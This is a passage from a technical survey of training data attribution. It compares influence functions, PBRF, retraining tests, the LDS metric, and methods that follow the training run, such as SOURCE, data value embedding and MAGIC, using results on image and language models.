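For larger networks, Basu and colleagues took the 40 most influential training images for one test image and retrained from the checkpoint for 6% of the original number of steps. The table gives the rank correlations for the test image with the highest loss.

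| Network | MNIST, weight decay | MNIST, none | CIFAR-10, weight decay | CIFAR-10, none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small CNN | 0.87 | 0.35 | – | – |
| LeNet | 0.51 | 0.12 | 0.69 | 0.09 |
| VGG13 | 0.44 | 0.31 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| VGG14 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.59 | 0.64 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.14 |

Weight decay helped every network on MNIST but hurt three of the five on CIFAR-10. Each number comes from one test image and 40 deletions, so differences of 0.1 or 0.2 may be chance. The results also depend on which test and training images are used. For ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, the correlation fell from 0.36 to 0.09 when Basu and colleagues used a test image with a median loss. In the small CNN, predictions were much worse for training images from the 30th percentile of influence than for the most influential ones.

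On ImageNet, with a ResNet-50, the correlations for two test images were below 0.15, and the retraining results varied a lot. Basu and colleagues suspected that the original model had not converged. To check, they trained it on all the images for two more epochs, the same length as each retraining run. The loss on one test image fell by 0.679 and the loss on the other rose by 0.066. Removing one image out of 1.2 million is unlikely to change the loss by anywhere near 0.679, so even small differences in the extra training could hide the effect of removing it.

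In *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023) checked the formula on problems where the convexity assumption holds, then re-examined the earlier experiments. According to *Better Hessians Matter* (Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues, 2025), Epifano's group attributes part of the apparent fragility to how the tests were designed.

### Five gaps between the formula and retraining

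Bae and colleagues looked for the source of the mismatch by changing the retraining procedure one step at a time until it matched the influence formula. At each step, they measured how far the network's outputs on the training data moved. In each setting, they removed 20 random examples, one at a time. The table gives the average distances for an image classifier, a language model and a small fully connected network (MLP) that predicts the strength of concrete.

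| Gap | What changes at this step | MLP, Concrete | ResNet-20, MNIST | Transformer, Penn Treebank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-start | Retraining begins at the checkpoint, not at the original random weights | 0.079 | 4.43 | 57.9 |
| Proximity | A penalty equivalent to damping pulls the weights towards the checkpoint | 0.002 | 4.06 | 30.8 |
| Non-convergence | A loss that has its minimum at the checkpoint replaces the training loss | 0.082 | 4.94 | 61.7 |
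| Linearisation | A linear approximation replaces the network | 0.000 | 0.001 | 5.0 |
| Solver | An iterative method approximates the inverse | 0.001 | 0.002 | 3.3 |

For logistic regression, which satisfies the derivation's assumptions, all five gaps were zero to three decimal places. For neural networks, the first three gaps were usually far larger than the last two. Gaps in different columns are not comparable because the networks have different outputs, and the gaps within a column do not add up because one step can partly undo another.

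The language model was a two-layer transformer trained on Penn Treebank, a small collection of English text. Bae and colleagues stopped training it after ten epochs because it had started to overfit, and its largest gap was the non-convergence gap. They also trained an MLP on MNIST for between 100 and 9,000 epochs, and the non-convergence gap shrank as training went on.

### The proximal Bregman response function

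The third step in the table uses the behavioural loss from the previous section. Bae and colleagues write it with a Bregman divergence, which measures how far a convex loss lies above its own tangent. If b is the network's output for an example at the checkpoint and a is a new output, the divergence is

D(a, b) = ℓ(a) − ℓ(b) − ∇ℓ(b)ᵀ(a − b).

Averaging D over the training examples gives the behavioural loss for both squared error and cross-entropy. With w as the checkpoint and w′ as the variable weights, the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF) for removing z is the w′ that minimises

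(1/n) Σᵢ D(fᵢ(w′), fᵢ(w)) − (1/n)ℓ(z, w′) + (ρ/2)‖w′ − w‖².

The first term holds the predictions in place, the second raises the loss on the removed example, and the third keeps the weights close to the checkpoint. Since the behavioural loss has no slope at the checkpoint, the gradient g never enters, and neither the Newton shift nor the cross term appears. If one then replaces the network by a linear approximation and D by a quadratic, the solution is

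w′ = w + (1/n)(G + ρI)⁻¹∇ℓ(z, w),

which is exactly the damped influence formula.

Bae and colleagues compared the predicted changes in test loss with the changes under each procedure. Cold-start retraining begins from the original random weights and warm-start retraining from the checkpoint. These are the Pearson correlations on MNIST:

| Network | Cold-start retraining | Warm-start retraining | PBRF |
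|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

With 20 deletions, any correlation between about −0.44 and 0.44 could easily be chance. Most of the retraining results fall in that range, while all the PBRF results are far above it. (A second table in the paper gives −0.10 instead of −0.55 for what appears to be the same MLP comparison.) The retraining correlations are lower than many that Basu and colleagues found, perhaps because Bae and colleagues removed random examples instead of the most influential ones. Removing a random example usually changes so little that noise from retraining can hide the effect.

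### Whether PBRF is what users want

PBRF and the influence function formula both treat the checkpoint as optimal, start from it, and use the same damping. The high correlations between them therefore show that the linear approximation and the solver work well, but not that PBRF is the quantity someone using an influence function wants to know.

PBRF and retraining give different results for the training example whose loss equals the average loss. Suppose the two-weight loss comes from squared error in a linear model with 100 examples, and there is no damping. Under PBRF, removing this example moves the weights by about (0.001, 0.01), as the formula predicts, because PBRF keeps the outputs on the other examples close to their current values instead of fitting them to the targets. Under retraining to the minimum, removing the example doesn't change the final weights. The PBRF result may suit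 someone who wants to know which examples would still change the weights of a partly trained network, but it would mislead someone who wants to know what a network trained without the example would have been like.

Bae and colleagues reply that common uses of influence functions, such as finding mislabelled examples, do not need exact retraining. In their test on MNIST with corrupted labels, both PBRF and influence functions helped find the errors. They also regard the effect of extra training as a nuisance, because if one removes an example from an unfinished run and continues training, most of the change comes from the extra training rather than the removal. On this view, influence functions are arguably more useful than retraining.

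They tested this reply in a way that does not depend on PBRF. From each checkpoint they ran two continuations with the ordinary training loss, one with all the data and one without the example. They then added the difference between the two sets of final weights to the checkpoint. The correlations with the influence formula, here computed with the plain Hessian, rose sharply:

| Dataset (all MLPs) | Warm-start retraining | Two continuations, subtracted | PBRF |
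|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete | 0.24 | 0.52 | 0.85 |
| Energy | 0.44 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| MNIST | 0.21 | 0.73 | 0.98 |
| FashionMNIST | 0.05 | 0.69 | 0.91 |

This is the best evidence that unfinished training caused much of the mismatch in these small networks. Subtracting a constant from the test losses would not change the correlation for a single test example, so the subtraction probably helps because it is done in the weights. The test loss is then evaluated near the original checkpoint, where the gradient in the influence formula was computed, rather than at the end of the extra training, where the slope may be quite different.

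The nuisance argument applies to continuing the run, but not to retraining from scratch for the original number of epochs, which compares two unfinished networks, neither with extra training. The cold-start runs by Bae and colleagues don't make this comparison, because they lasted 50% longer than the original training. Estimating the difference between the two networks without retraining requires a method that follows the training run, and the influence formula uses only the last checkpoint.

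### Removing groups instead of single examples

Most recent tests retrain from scratch but remove many examples at once. They use the linear datamodeling score (LDS), which Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products*, credit to the earlier attribution method TRAK. One draws random subsets of the training data, usually 100 subsets that each keep half of it, and retrains a model on each. For a given query, such as a test image, one then computes two numbers per subset:

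- the actual output of the retrained model on the query, averaged over several random seeds;
- the predicted output, which is the sum of the influence scores of all the examples in the subset.

The LDS is the rank correlation between the two lists, averaged over queries. It is 1 if the scores put the subsets in exactly the right order and about 0 if they carry no information.

Tests moved from removing single examples to removing groups mainly because of noise. Two training runs on identical data give different networks if they start from different random weights or see the data in a different order. The effect of one example is often much smaller than that difference, so measuring it may take an extremely large number of runs, as Wang and colleagues note. If the effects of single examples have a standard deviation of τ and add up, the effects of keeping different random halves of n examples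 have a standard deviation of about τ√n/2. For the 6,144 images in one of Wang and colleagues' datasets, this is about 39τ, while the noise of a training run stays about the same as when one example is removed.

The assumption that effects add up has some support from earlier work, cited by Wang and colleagues, which found model predictions to be approximately linear in which examples the training set includes. But the LDS cannot detect a constant error in the influence scores, like the one in the one-weight example, where every score was too low by 1. All the subsets have the same size, so adding the same number to every score changes every prediction by the same amount and leaves the ranking unchanged. The LDS can still detect the part of the cross term that differs between examples. It is also sensitive to outliers, since one badly inflated score affects the sum for every subset that contains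 the example.

### Better solvers

Wang and colleagues used the LDS to find out how much accuracy is lost in approximating the inverse. Scoring all the training examples for one query requires the vector x = (G + ρI)⁻¹v, where v is the gradient of the query's output. A standard method starts from a guess and repeats

x ← x − α[(G + ρI)x − v]

with a small step size α. This is gradient descent on a quadratic, so it is slow in flat directions, just as training was in the two-weight example. Stopping after J steps has roughly the same effect as increasing the damping by 1/(αJ).

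A cheaper alternative is EK-FAC. It keeps the eigenvectors of the K-FAC approximation but measures the curvature along each of them again. It gives an answer at once, but more computation does not improve that answer. Wang and colleagues combine the two methods in an algorithm called ASTRA, which repeats

x ← x − α(P + ρI)⁻¹[(G + ρI)x − v],

where P is the EK-FAC matrix. Starting from zero with α = 1, the first step gives the EK-FAC answer and later steps correct it. ASTRA needed 200 to 300 steps in their experiments, whereas the standard method can take thousands.

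In many settings, influence functions computed with ASTRA reached an LDS of around 0.5. Averaging the scores from several models trained with different seeds often raised it to 0.6. The gain over EK-FAC was largest for a convolutional network, a ResNet-9 trained on 3,072 CIFAR-10 images. Its averaged scores had an LDS of 0.6 with ASTRA and 0.25 with EK-FAC. Both methods used the same damping and the same checkpoints, so the improvement must come from the better inverse.

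This seems to contradict Bae and colleagues, who found that solver error was tiny. But they ran an iterative solver for 5,000 to 10,000 steps, which is far more accurate than using EK-FAC. Solver error can be small when an iterative solver runs for enough steps, but large with the approximations that are practical for big models.

Hong and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from small networks trained on images of 8 × 8 pixels. A better inverse consistently helped in their experiments, though they point out that it need not, since the formula holds only under restrictive assumptions. Most of the shortfall came from K-FAC's inaccurate eigenvalues, which EK-FAC is designed to correct.

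Wang and colleagues also tested which directions matter by restricting the calculation, on MNIST and FashionMNIST, to directions whose curvature exceeded a threshold, which they varied from 10⁻¹ to 10⁻⁵. Leaving out the flatter directions lowered the LDS considerably. This is a problem for unfinished checkpoints, because the weights tend to be farthest from the stationary point along the flat directions.

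Damping can partly make up for this. Wang and colleagues set ρ according to the length and step size of the training run, following a rule from SOURCE, a method that follows the run itself. They used 0.0052 for a FashionMNIST network trained for 20 epochs and 0.10 for one trained for three epochs with 30% of its labels randomised. The shorter run had less time to fit the flat directions, and the stronger damping reduces the effect of those directions on the scores.

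Most of the networks in these experiments trained with a constant step size, so noise was probably still moving their weights when training stopped. Influence functions still predicted the results of retraining fairly well, with an LDS of 0.5. Unfinished training may explain part of the gap between 0.6 and a perfect score of 1. Other possible causes are that different seeds lead to different minima, that the effects of examples are not quite additive, and that the retraining results are noisy. The experiments do not separate these causes, but for the ResNet-9, the EK-FAC approximation alone lowered the score by 0.35.

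### Retraining language models

Fine-tuning a small language model takes little enough compute to repeat many times. For their test on GPT-2, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned 1,000 copies for three epochs each, using ten seeds for each of 100 subsets of WikiText-2. *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (2026) follows a similar protocol, using published retraining results. It adds a second test that ranks the training passages by their total influence on 50 validation passages and measures the perplexity of retrained models on the same 50.

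In retraining tests on fine-tuned models, the original model and its retrained copies start from the same pretrained weights, which removes much of the warm-start gap. Each copy trains only briefly, at a small step size. These tests cover only the influence of the fine-tuning data. The influence of pretraining data is harder to check because each retraining run has to start from random weights.

Two studies from late 2026 tested influence functions by retraining small models. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) examined how a model with 67 million weights learns grammar. To validate the influence scores, the study trained 270 models with different groups of sentences removed. The paper accepts that influence functions approximate the PBRF and not the result of retraining without an example. It also cautions that its validation does not show that the scores predict the size of the effect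 of retraining. If many sentences teach the same rule, removing any one of them may have no effect even though removing all of them would.

In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested whether training examples with high influence scores contain what a model needed to learn. They trained GPT-2-type models on between 68 million and 5.6 billion tokens. For each grammatical phenomenon, such as the use of "himself" and "herself", they trained one model on all the data and another on the data without the sentences that contained it. If only the first model preferred the correct sentence in a test pair, it had presumably learned the phenomenon from the removed sentences, so those sentences should receive high influence scores. They ran a similar test for facts, such as which city is the capital of Poland.

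High-scoring examples were relevant on average but did not always contain the phenomenon or fact in question. How relevant they were, and in what way, depended on the task, the size of the model and the approximation. Earlier evidence on facts was also mixed. Sindlinger and colleagues cite a study of models with 7 and 35 billion weights in which documents supporting a fact were among the 500 highest-scoring in only 30–55% of cases. In another study, a keyword search was better than an influence method at finding such documents.

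These results do not show how much of the error comes from unfinished training. Sindlinger and colleagues compressed the gradients and scaled them to unit length, so their scores differ from those given by the original formula for reasons unrelated to convergence. Using more tokens also changed the training data and, for the larger budgets, the size of the model.

A test could isolate the effect of unfinished training by computing influence scores for one model at several checkpoints, using the same accurate solver each time, and comparing each checkpoint's scores with the results of retraining from scratch for the same number of steps. Hong and colleagues similarly varied the length of training, but their networks classified small images of digits. For language models, the most direct measurement of the non-convergence gap is still Bae and colleagues' 2022 measurement on a two-layer transformer.

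## Attribution that follows training or samples around the checkpoint

A training example changes the weights only through the training steps that use it, so one can estimate its effect by differentiating through those steps, whether or not they end at a minimum. Another approach, which also doesn't require a zero gradient, samples many weight settings near the checkpoint and measures how the losses on different examples vary together.

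### Carrying an example's effect through training

Suppose gradient descent starts from fixed weights w₀ and minimises L(w) − εℓ(z, w). Ordinary training has ε = 0, and ε = 1/n removes the example z. Each step is

wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − η[∇L(wₜ) − ε∇ℓ(z, wₜ)].

Let rₜ be the derivative of wₜ with respect to ε at ε = 0. A small change in ε moves wₜ, which changes the gradient of L by Hₜrₜ, and it also changes how much ∇ℓ counts. Differentiating both sides gives

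rₜ₊₁ = (I − ηHₜ)rₜ + η∇ℓ(z, wₜ).

The starting weights don't depend on z, so r₀ = 0. After T steps, the predicted effect of removing z is r_T/n. This method is called unrolled differentiation. The factor I − ηHₜ carries the accumulated effect forward and shrinks it in curved directions, where later steps undo earlier changes. The last term adds z's contribution from the current step. With small batches, Hₜ is the Hessian of the current batch, and the last term appears only when the batch contains z.

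In the one-weight example, ten steps from w = 0 with η = 0.1 reach w = 3.26. If we leave the training number 14 out of every step but still divide by ten, training reaches 2.44, a change of −0.81. Unrolling predicts −0.78. The influence formula, evaluated at w = 3.26, predicts −1.07 because it assumes training has converged.

*Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) notes that this recursion can run alongside training without storing past weights or any full Hessian. But it needs a separate vector r, as large as the network, for each example or group one might remove. Working backwards from one query avoids these separate vectors but requires the weights from every step. The largest network to which anyone had applied exact unrolling had only 300,000 weights, according to *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (Bae,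 Lin and colleagues, 2024).

### Damping as a stand-in for unfinished training

On a quadratic loss, the recursion has a simple solution. If the example's gradient stays constant, its effect along an eigenvector with curvature h is that gradient multiplied by

η[1 + (1 − ηh) + … + (1 − ηh)^(T−1)] = (1 − (1 − ηh)^T)/h.

The influence formula instead multiplies by 1/h, the limit of this expression as training continues indefinitely, provided h is positive and the step size is stable. The table compares the multipliers for η = 0.1 and T = 100. Its first two curvatures come from the two-weight example.

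| Curvature h | Unrolled, 100 steps | Influence formula | With damping ρ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| 0.1 | 6.3 | 10 | 5 |
| 0 | 10 | Undefined | 10 |
| −0.1 | 17 | −10 | Undefined |

Training has long finished in the steep direction, so the methods nearly agree in the first row. In the flat direction, 100 steps have produced less than two thirds of the eventual effect. The damping in the last column is 1/(ηT), which Bae and colleagues derive by matching the unrolled multiplier at both extremes of curvature. For positive curvature and small ηh, the damped multiplier never exceeds the unrolled one and is at most about 23% smaller. Besides making the matrix invertible, damping therefore reflects the length of training, since ρ is roughly one over the sum of the step sizes.

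This account fails along a direction of negative curvature (last row), where an example's effect grows during training and no single damping constant reproduces that growth. The Gauss-Newton matrix removes the negative eigenvalue, but if zero replaces it, the multiplier is 10 instead of 17.

The right damping also depends on the optimiser. With momentum β, the effective step size is η/(1 − β), so a momentum of 0.9 divides ρ by ten. For an optimiser that multiplies the gradient by a matrix P, as Adam does, the damping term changes from ρI to ρP⁻¹. Each weight then gets its own damping, and the weights on which the optimiser takes the smallest steps get the most.

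### SOURCE: cutting the run into segments

A single damping constant treats the Hessian and the example's gradient as fixed for the whole run. SOURCE, the method that Bae and colleagues propose, makes that assumption only within segments of the run. It averages the curvature and gradients over the checkpoints in each segment. For a segment of K steps, the example's contribution is

(1/n)(I − exp(−ηKH))H⁻¹∇ℓ,

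where exp is the matrix exponential, a smooth version of the product of the factors I − ηH. The contribution is then multiplied by exp(−ηKH) for every later segment, using that segment's own curvature, step size and length.

In the flat direction of the two-weight example, the last 50 of 100 steps contribute 3.95 to the multiplier. The first 50 would contribute the same amount on their own, but the later steps shrink that to 2.39, so the total is again 6.3. In the steep direction, the later steps shrink the first half's contribution to almost nothing.

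SOURCE also treats the gradients and Hessians at different steps as statistically independent, although consecutive checkpoints are clearly related. It approximates the curvature with EK-FAC. For most tasks, the experiments used six checkpoints in three segments. This table gives the LDS on FashionMNIST for scores from one trained model and scores combined across ten.

| Method | Follows the run | Uses curvature | One model | Ten models |
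|---|---|---|---|---|
| TracIn | Yes | No | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| Hydra | Yes | No | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| Influence functions | No | Yes | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| SOURCE, averaging weights in each segment | Yes | Yes | 0.42 | 0.48 |
| SOURCE | Yes | Yes | 0.46 | 0.53 |

TracIn sums the dot products of training and query gradients at several checkpoints. Hydra unrolls the training run but sets the Hessian to zero, so an example's contribution never fades. Following the run without curvature therefore worked less well than using curvature only at the final checkpoint.

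The comparison with influence functions is weakened by their damping, which Bae and colleagues set to only 10⁻⁸, to avoid numerical problems. The FashionMNIST run had about 1,900 steps with an effective step size of 0.3, so their own rule gives a damping of about 0.005 for one third of the run, close to the value in the later ASTRA experiments. Better damping alone might therefore explain some of the gain from 0.30 to 0.46.

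Two further tests examined unfinished training more directly. In one, Bae and colleagues trained networks for only three epochs on data with 30% of the targets corrupted. Influence functions, which had beaten TracIn on longer runs, did worse than TracIn here, and SOURCE did best. The other test used linear and logistic regression, where the loss is convex and different random seeds cannot lead to different minima. They varied the number of training epochs and matched it when retraining. SOURCE was clearly ahead after a few epochs, and the gap narrowed as training went on. When they solved for the exact optimum instead, influence functions predicted even the effect of removing a single training example well.

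The regression test is the clearest evidence that stopping training early harms influence functions, because it rules out most other explanations. It does not show how large the harm is for a deep network, and well-chosen damping might have reduced the harm seen in the test.

SOURCE also handles training in stages. Bae and colleagues trained networks on one set of images and then on another, and asked how the first set affected the final model. SOURCE predicted the effects of retraining better than influence functions, which cannot represent separate stages and had to treat both sets as one dataset at a joint optimum. But the networks were small, and the language-model test used a fine-tuned GPT-2 with about 120 million weights. Bae and colleagues warn that gradients and Hessians may change drastically during the pretraining of large transformers, which would require more segments and more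 computation.

### The order of the data in a single run

SOURCE estimates an example's effect averaged over the random order of the data. A language model often sees each document once, at a particular step, and documents seen later can overwrite its effect. Wang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence*, ask what would have happened if one step had left the example out and everything else about the run had stayed the same. If the example appears at step s, unrolling gives the change in the weights as

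η_s(I − η_(T−1)H_(T−1)) … (I − η_(s+1)H_(s+1))∇ℓ(z, w_s).

They call this vector the data value embedding. Its dot product with the gradient of a query's loss at the final checkpoint estimates the example's effect on the query. In the two-weight example with η = 0.1, an update keeps 61% of its effect after 50 further steps in the flat direction, but only 0.6% after ten in the steep direction. So two copies of a document can have very different effects, although the influence formula always gives them the same score.

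Wang and colleagues avoid computing Hessians by replacing each one with the sum of outer products of the batch's gradients. This sum is the Gauss-Newton matrix when the softmax is treated as part of the network. The approximation lets them work backwards from the last training step, subtracting from each example's contribution the part that later examples with similar gradients would have supplied anyway. They also ignore curvature between layers and compress the gradients by random projection. Their formula is for plain SGD, although they trained their language models with AdamW.

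The method's accuracy tests used small networks trained on MNIST. Wang and colleagues removed each of 100 random images in turn and retrained with the same initial weights and batch order. For a convolutional network trained for ten epochs, the rank correlation between the method's estimates and the true effects was 0.82 when they removed the image from the last epoch only, and 0.68 when they removed it from all epochs. In a fully connected network, influence functions had almost no correlation with the true effects. These correlations are not LDS scores and are not comparable with the SOURCE table. Fixing the random seeds removes the noise that makes single deletions so hard to predict.

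Data value embedding's advantage over influence functions varied between practical tasks. In finding mislabelled CIFAR-10 images, it scored 0.667 and influence functions scored 0.654, where 0.5 is chance. That difference is well within the variation between runs. Its advantage was larger in choosing training data. A network trained on the 20% of examples it ranked highest reached 39.1% accuracy, compared with 32.0% for influence functions and 35.0% for a random choice.

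Wang and colleagues also prove that the error of unrolling stays bounded however many steps training takes, but two assumptions limit this guarantee. The first is that the step size at step t of T is C/√(Tt). These step sizes never sum to more than 2C, so increasing T divides the same amount of training into finer steps. The second is that the Hessian's largest eigenvalue shrinks in proportion to 1/√t, whereas it often rose in the sharpness measurements described earlier.

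### Exact derivatives through training

*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) computes the exact derivative of a query's loss with respect to the weight of every training example by backpropagating through the whole training run, so it doesn't need to approximate the Hessian. The calculation starts with the gradient of the query's loss at the final checkpoint. At each earlier step, it reloads the optimiser's state, adds up how the examples in that batch affected the result, and passes the gradient back one step. The state includes Adam's running averages, so Adam needs no special approximation.

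Storing the state at every step would take too much memory, so the algorithm keeps a number of states proportional to log T and recomputes the others. This takes about T + T log T training steps in total.

As in the work on data value embedding, Ilyas and Engstrom fixed the initial weights, the data order and all other randomness. They retrained models, each time leaving out a random 1% of the data. For a ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10, the LDS was 0.96, compared with 0.25 for existing methods. For Gemma-2B, a language model with about two billion weights that they fine-tuned to follow instructions, the LDS was 0.97, while existing methods did no better than guessing. The predicted losses were also close in value to the actual losses, which the LDS doesn't measure.

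Part of this advantage comes from testing predictions for a single training run. An attribution method that perfectly predicts the average result over many runs will still miss the variation due to one run's initial weights and data order. The existing methods target the average, so the test judged them on a task they were not designed for. The scores therefore do not show how much of the improvement comes from dropping the assumption that the model is at an optimum and how much from following the right run.

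The derivative is exact, but the prediction is a straight-line extrapolation from training on all the data. In the one-weight example, it gave −0.78 instead of −0.81. The error grows with the share of data removed, and the LDS fell when Ilyas and Engstrom dropped up to 20% of the data.

A straight line also works only if the training procedure is smooth, meaning that a small change in an example's weight changes the derivative only slightly. Many standard procedures are not smooth, and finding a smooth variant can take work. A simple workaround is to train for a few hundred steps and treat the result as the starting point, but this leaves out the influence of the data used in those steps.

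### When unrolling leads back to influence functions

Mlodozeniec and colleagues prove that unrolling can give the same answer as the influence formula if training goes on long enough, without assuming that the loss is convex or has a unique minimum. When the weights converge to a local minimum, the unrolled response r converges to H⁺∇ℓ(z, w) plus a component in the directions where H is zero, where H⁺ is the pseudoinverse of H. The theorem assumes a loss with smooth second derivatives, which ReLU networks lack, and several other conditions.

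| Condition | What can happen without it |
|---|---|
| Step sizes shrink towards zero, but their sum is infinite | Noise keeps the weights moving, or training stops early |
| Weights and responses stay bounded | The weights of a classifier that fits its data can grow forever |
| The weights reach a minimum, not a saddle | The response grows without limit |
| The example's gradient has no component in the flat directions | The response grows with every step |
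| Non-zero eigenvalues stay away from zero | The influence formula can give arbitrarily large values |
| Gradient descent with tiny steps settles quickly near the minima | The proof no longer applies |

The quadratic case shows how fast the response can grow. With h = 0 and η = 0.1, the multiplier is 10 after 100 steps and 100 after 1,000. With h = −0.1, it grows from 17 to about 210,000 between the same two points.

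Even when every condition holds, the influence formula misses the component in the flat directions, which depends on the path training took. Mlodozeniec and colleagues tested how much this component matters on the Concrete regression dataset. The gradient of the quantity they wanted to predict lay almost entirely outside the flat directions, so the missing component hardly affected the predictions. The correlation between the two methods' predictions rose to about 0.9 late in training and was higher with smaller step sizes.

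The theorem therefore justifies influence functions for a network that has nearly converged, and the Concrete experiment suggests that a small regression network can get close enough to convergence. The theorem does not cover a language model trained for less than one pass through the data, with a step size that ends at a tenth of its peak.

Mlodozeniec and colleagues also propose a broader target for attribution: the whole distribution of models that random training can produce. Removing an example may change the spread of these models' predictions without moving the average much. In a small regression problem, removing the example with the largest effect on the average prediction left the spread similar, while removing a neighbouring example made it much larger. The usual LDS compares only averages, so an attribution method can score well and still miss examples that mainly affect the spread.

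### Sampling around the checkpoint

Bayesian influence functions need neither a Hessian nor a record of training. Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, start from a probability distribution over weights near the checkpoint w*,

p(w) ∝ exp(−Σᵢ cᵢℓᵢ(w) − (γ/2)‖w − w*‖²),

where cᵢ is the weight of example i, normally 1, and γ is the localisation strength. They ask how the average of some quantity φ, such as the loss on a query, responds to a change in cᵢ. Differentiating the exponential brings down a factor of −ℓᵢ, and differentiating the normalising constant subtracts the product of the averages. The result is

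dE[φ]/dcᵢ = −(E[ℓᵢφ] − E[ℓᵢ]E[φ]) = −Cov(ℓᵢ, φ).

If the losses on a training example and a query rise and fall together as the weights vary, giving the example more weight lowers the query's loss. When the total loss is quadratic and ℓᵢ and φ are nearly linear over the sampled region, the covariance reduces to

−∇ℓᵢᵀ(nH + γI)⁻¹∇φ,

which is the damped influence formula with ρ = γ/n, apart from a factor of 1/n. Kreer and colleagues show that, more generally, the damped formula is the first term in an expansion of the covariance, and the later terms reflect curvature that the formula leaves out.

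At an unfinished checkpoint, the covariance has another advantage over the formula. The samples centre on a point downhill from the checkpoint, and the example's gradient at that point determines the leading term. In the one-weight example, the formula gave the training number 5.5 an influence of the wrong sign when training stopped at w = 6. Without the pull, the samples centre on w = 5 even if the sampler starts at 6. The influences of 14 and 5.5 on the weight are then 0.9 and 0.05, which are the correct values, 9 and 0.5, divided by the number of examples, ten. With γ = 10, the samples centre on 5.5 and the influences become 0.425 and 0. A strong pull brings back some of the error, but with a weak pull the covariance measures influence at weights that training never reached.

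Kreer and colleagues draw the samples with SGLD and compute the loss on every training example and every query at each draw. For a language model, the same draws give the influence of each token on every other token. In Pythia-2.8B, this linked "She" with the French "elle" and "3" with "three". For an image classifier, the highest-ranked training images were similar or identical to those that EK-FAC found. Such matches are reassuring, but they do not test the effect of removing the data. In retraining experiments, Kreer and colleagues report that their method matched the best classical influence functions and often beat strong ones.

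Sampling introduces its own errors. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026), which uses this method, describes the sample covariance as an unbiased estimator. That would be true of independent draws from the intended distribution, but Kreer and colleagues warn that SGLD may not produce such draws for a neural network. For example, if the sampler is still moving toward lower loss, losses that fall together will look related even if nothing else connects them.

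The inverse temperature and γ define the quantity being estimated, so drawing more samples cannot correct a poor choice of either. Kreer and colleagues found that LDS results were stable over a wide range of settings, but they acknowledge that nobody has a rigorous way to choose these settings.

### Influence that changes during training

An example's influence can also change from one checkpoint to the next. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) models training as an idealised Bayesian learning process that moves through distinct stages. Its theory predicts that influence rises and falls, peaking at the transitions between stages.

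A distribution split between two solutions shows why a peak might occur. Suppose the weights are at solution A with probability p and at solution B otherwise. If the loss on a training example is higher at A by a, and the loss on a query is higher at A by b, the covariance of the two losses is p(1 − p)ab. This is 0.25ab when the solutions are equally likely, but only about 0.01ab when p is 0.01 or 0.99. Near a transition, a little extra weight on one example can change which solution is more likely. Sampling around one checkpoint will show this effect only if the samples include both solutions, which a strong pull toward the checkpoint may prevent.

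Wang and colleagues measured changes in influence without a Bayesian model. They trained Pythia-410M on 1% of the Pile and estimated how strongly each batch affected the final model, after adjusting for the step size. Batches from the short warmup at the start had a large effect. Batches from the early and middle part of training had little effect, and after that, later batches had more. The gradients during warmup were so large that later steps did not erase their effect. After warmup, gradient sizes changed slowly, so a batch's effect depended mostly on how long it had to fade.

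They tested this pattern by selecting better training batches during only part of the run. Selecting only in the first 2,000 steps and after step 20,000 worked nearly as well as selecting throughout. This supports the pattern of influence on the final model but doesn't test the predicted peaks. When Wang and colleagues followed groups of examples across checkpoints, the groups' average influence mostly declined, but an average could hide brief peaks for individual examples.

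The order of the data can lower a training passage's measured influence even when the query is a copy of that passage. Wang and colleagues trained GPT-2 for three epochs and used a copy of one training passage, about a military video game, as the query. After the second and third epochs, the original passage had the highest influence. After the first epoch, a passage about the history of war ranked above it, because later training had largely overwritten the effect of the part of the run in which the original appeared.

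### Records, costs and the choice of question

These methods differ in what they need from the training run and in which kind of change they predict.

| Method | Information needed about the run | Main cost | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOURCE | Several checkpoints, step sizes and number of steps | About six times that of influence functions with six checkpoints | Average effect over random data orders |
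| Data value embedding | Compressed gradients for every example at every step | 171 GB of storage for Pythia-410M on 1% of the Pile | Effect of removing an example at a given step of one run |
| MAGIC | Starting state, data order and exact training code | Three to five training runs per query | Effect on one exactly repeatable run |
| Bayesian influence functions | None, but the training data | A pass over all examples and queries at each draw | Response of the sampled distribution |

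The methods suit different uses because their compute and storage needs differ. MAGIC computes the influence of all training examples on one query together, so it suits a single important prediction but requires a lot of compute for thousands. Data value embedding requires a lot of storage, but once the vectors are stored, each new query needs only its gradient and simple products. With the gradients already saved, Wang and colleagues computed embeddings about 16 times faster than a leading implementation of influence functions computed its equivalent. Sampling is useful for a few queries or for measuring influence between individual tokens, while EK-FAC needs less compute per query when there are many.

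Many developers publish only the final weights of their models, which rules out SOURCE and MAGIC because both need a training record. If a developer also publishes the step sizes and number of steps, one can at least set the damping from the length of training. Wang and colleagues suggest treating each gap between checkpoints as a single update when intermediate checkpoints exist but gradients are missing. This is a severe simplification when a gap covers thousands of steps.

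Predicting one run is an advantage when studying a deployed model, since another run with the same data might have behaved differently. Someone deciding whether to include a dataset in future training needs the average effect across runs instead. Ilyas and Engstrom point out that averaging accurate single-run predictions over several seeds would give that average, but each seed requires its own training run and attribution calculation.

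## Laplace approximations tested by error bars and model selection

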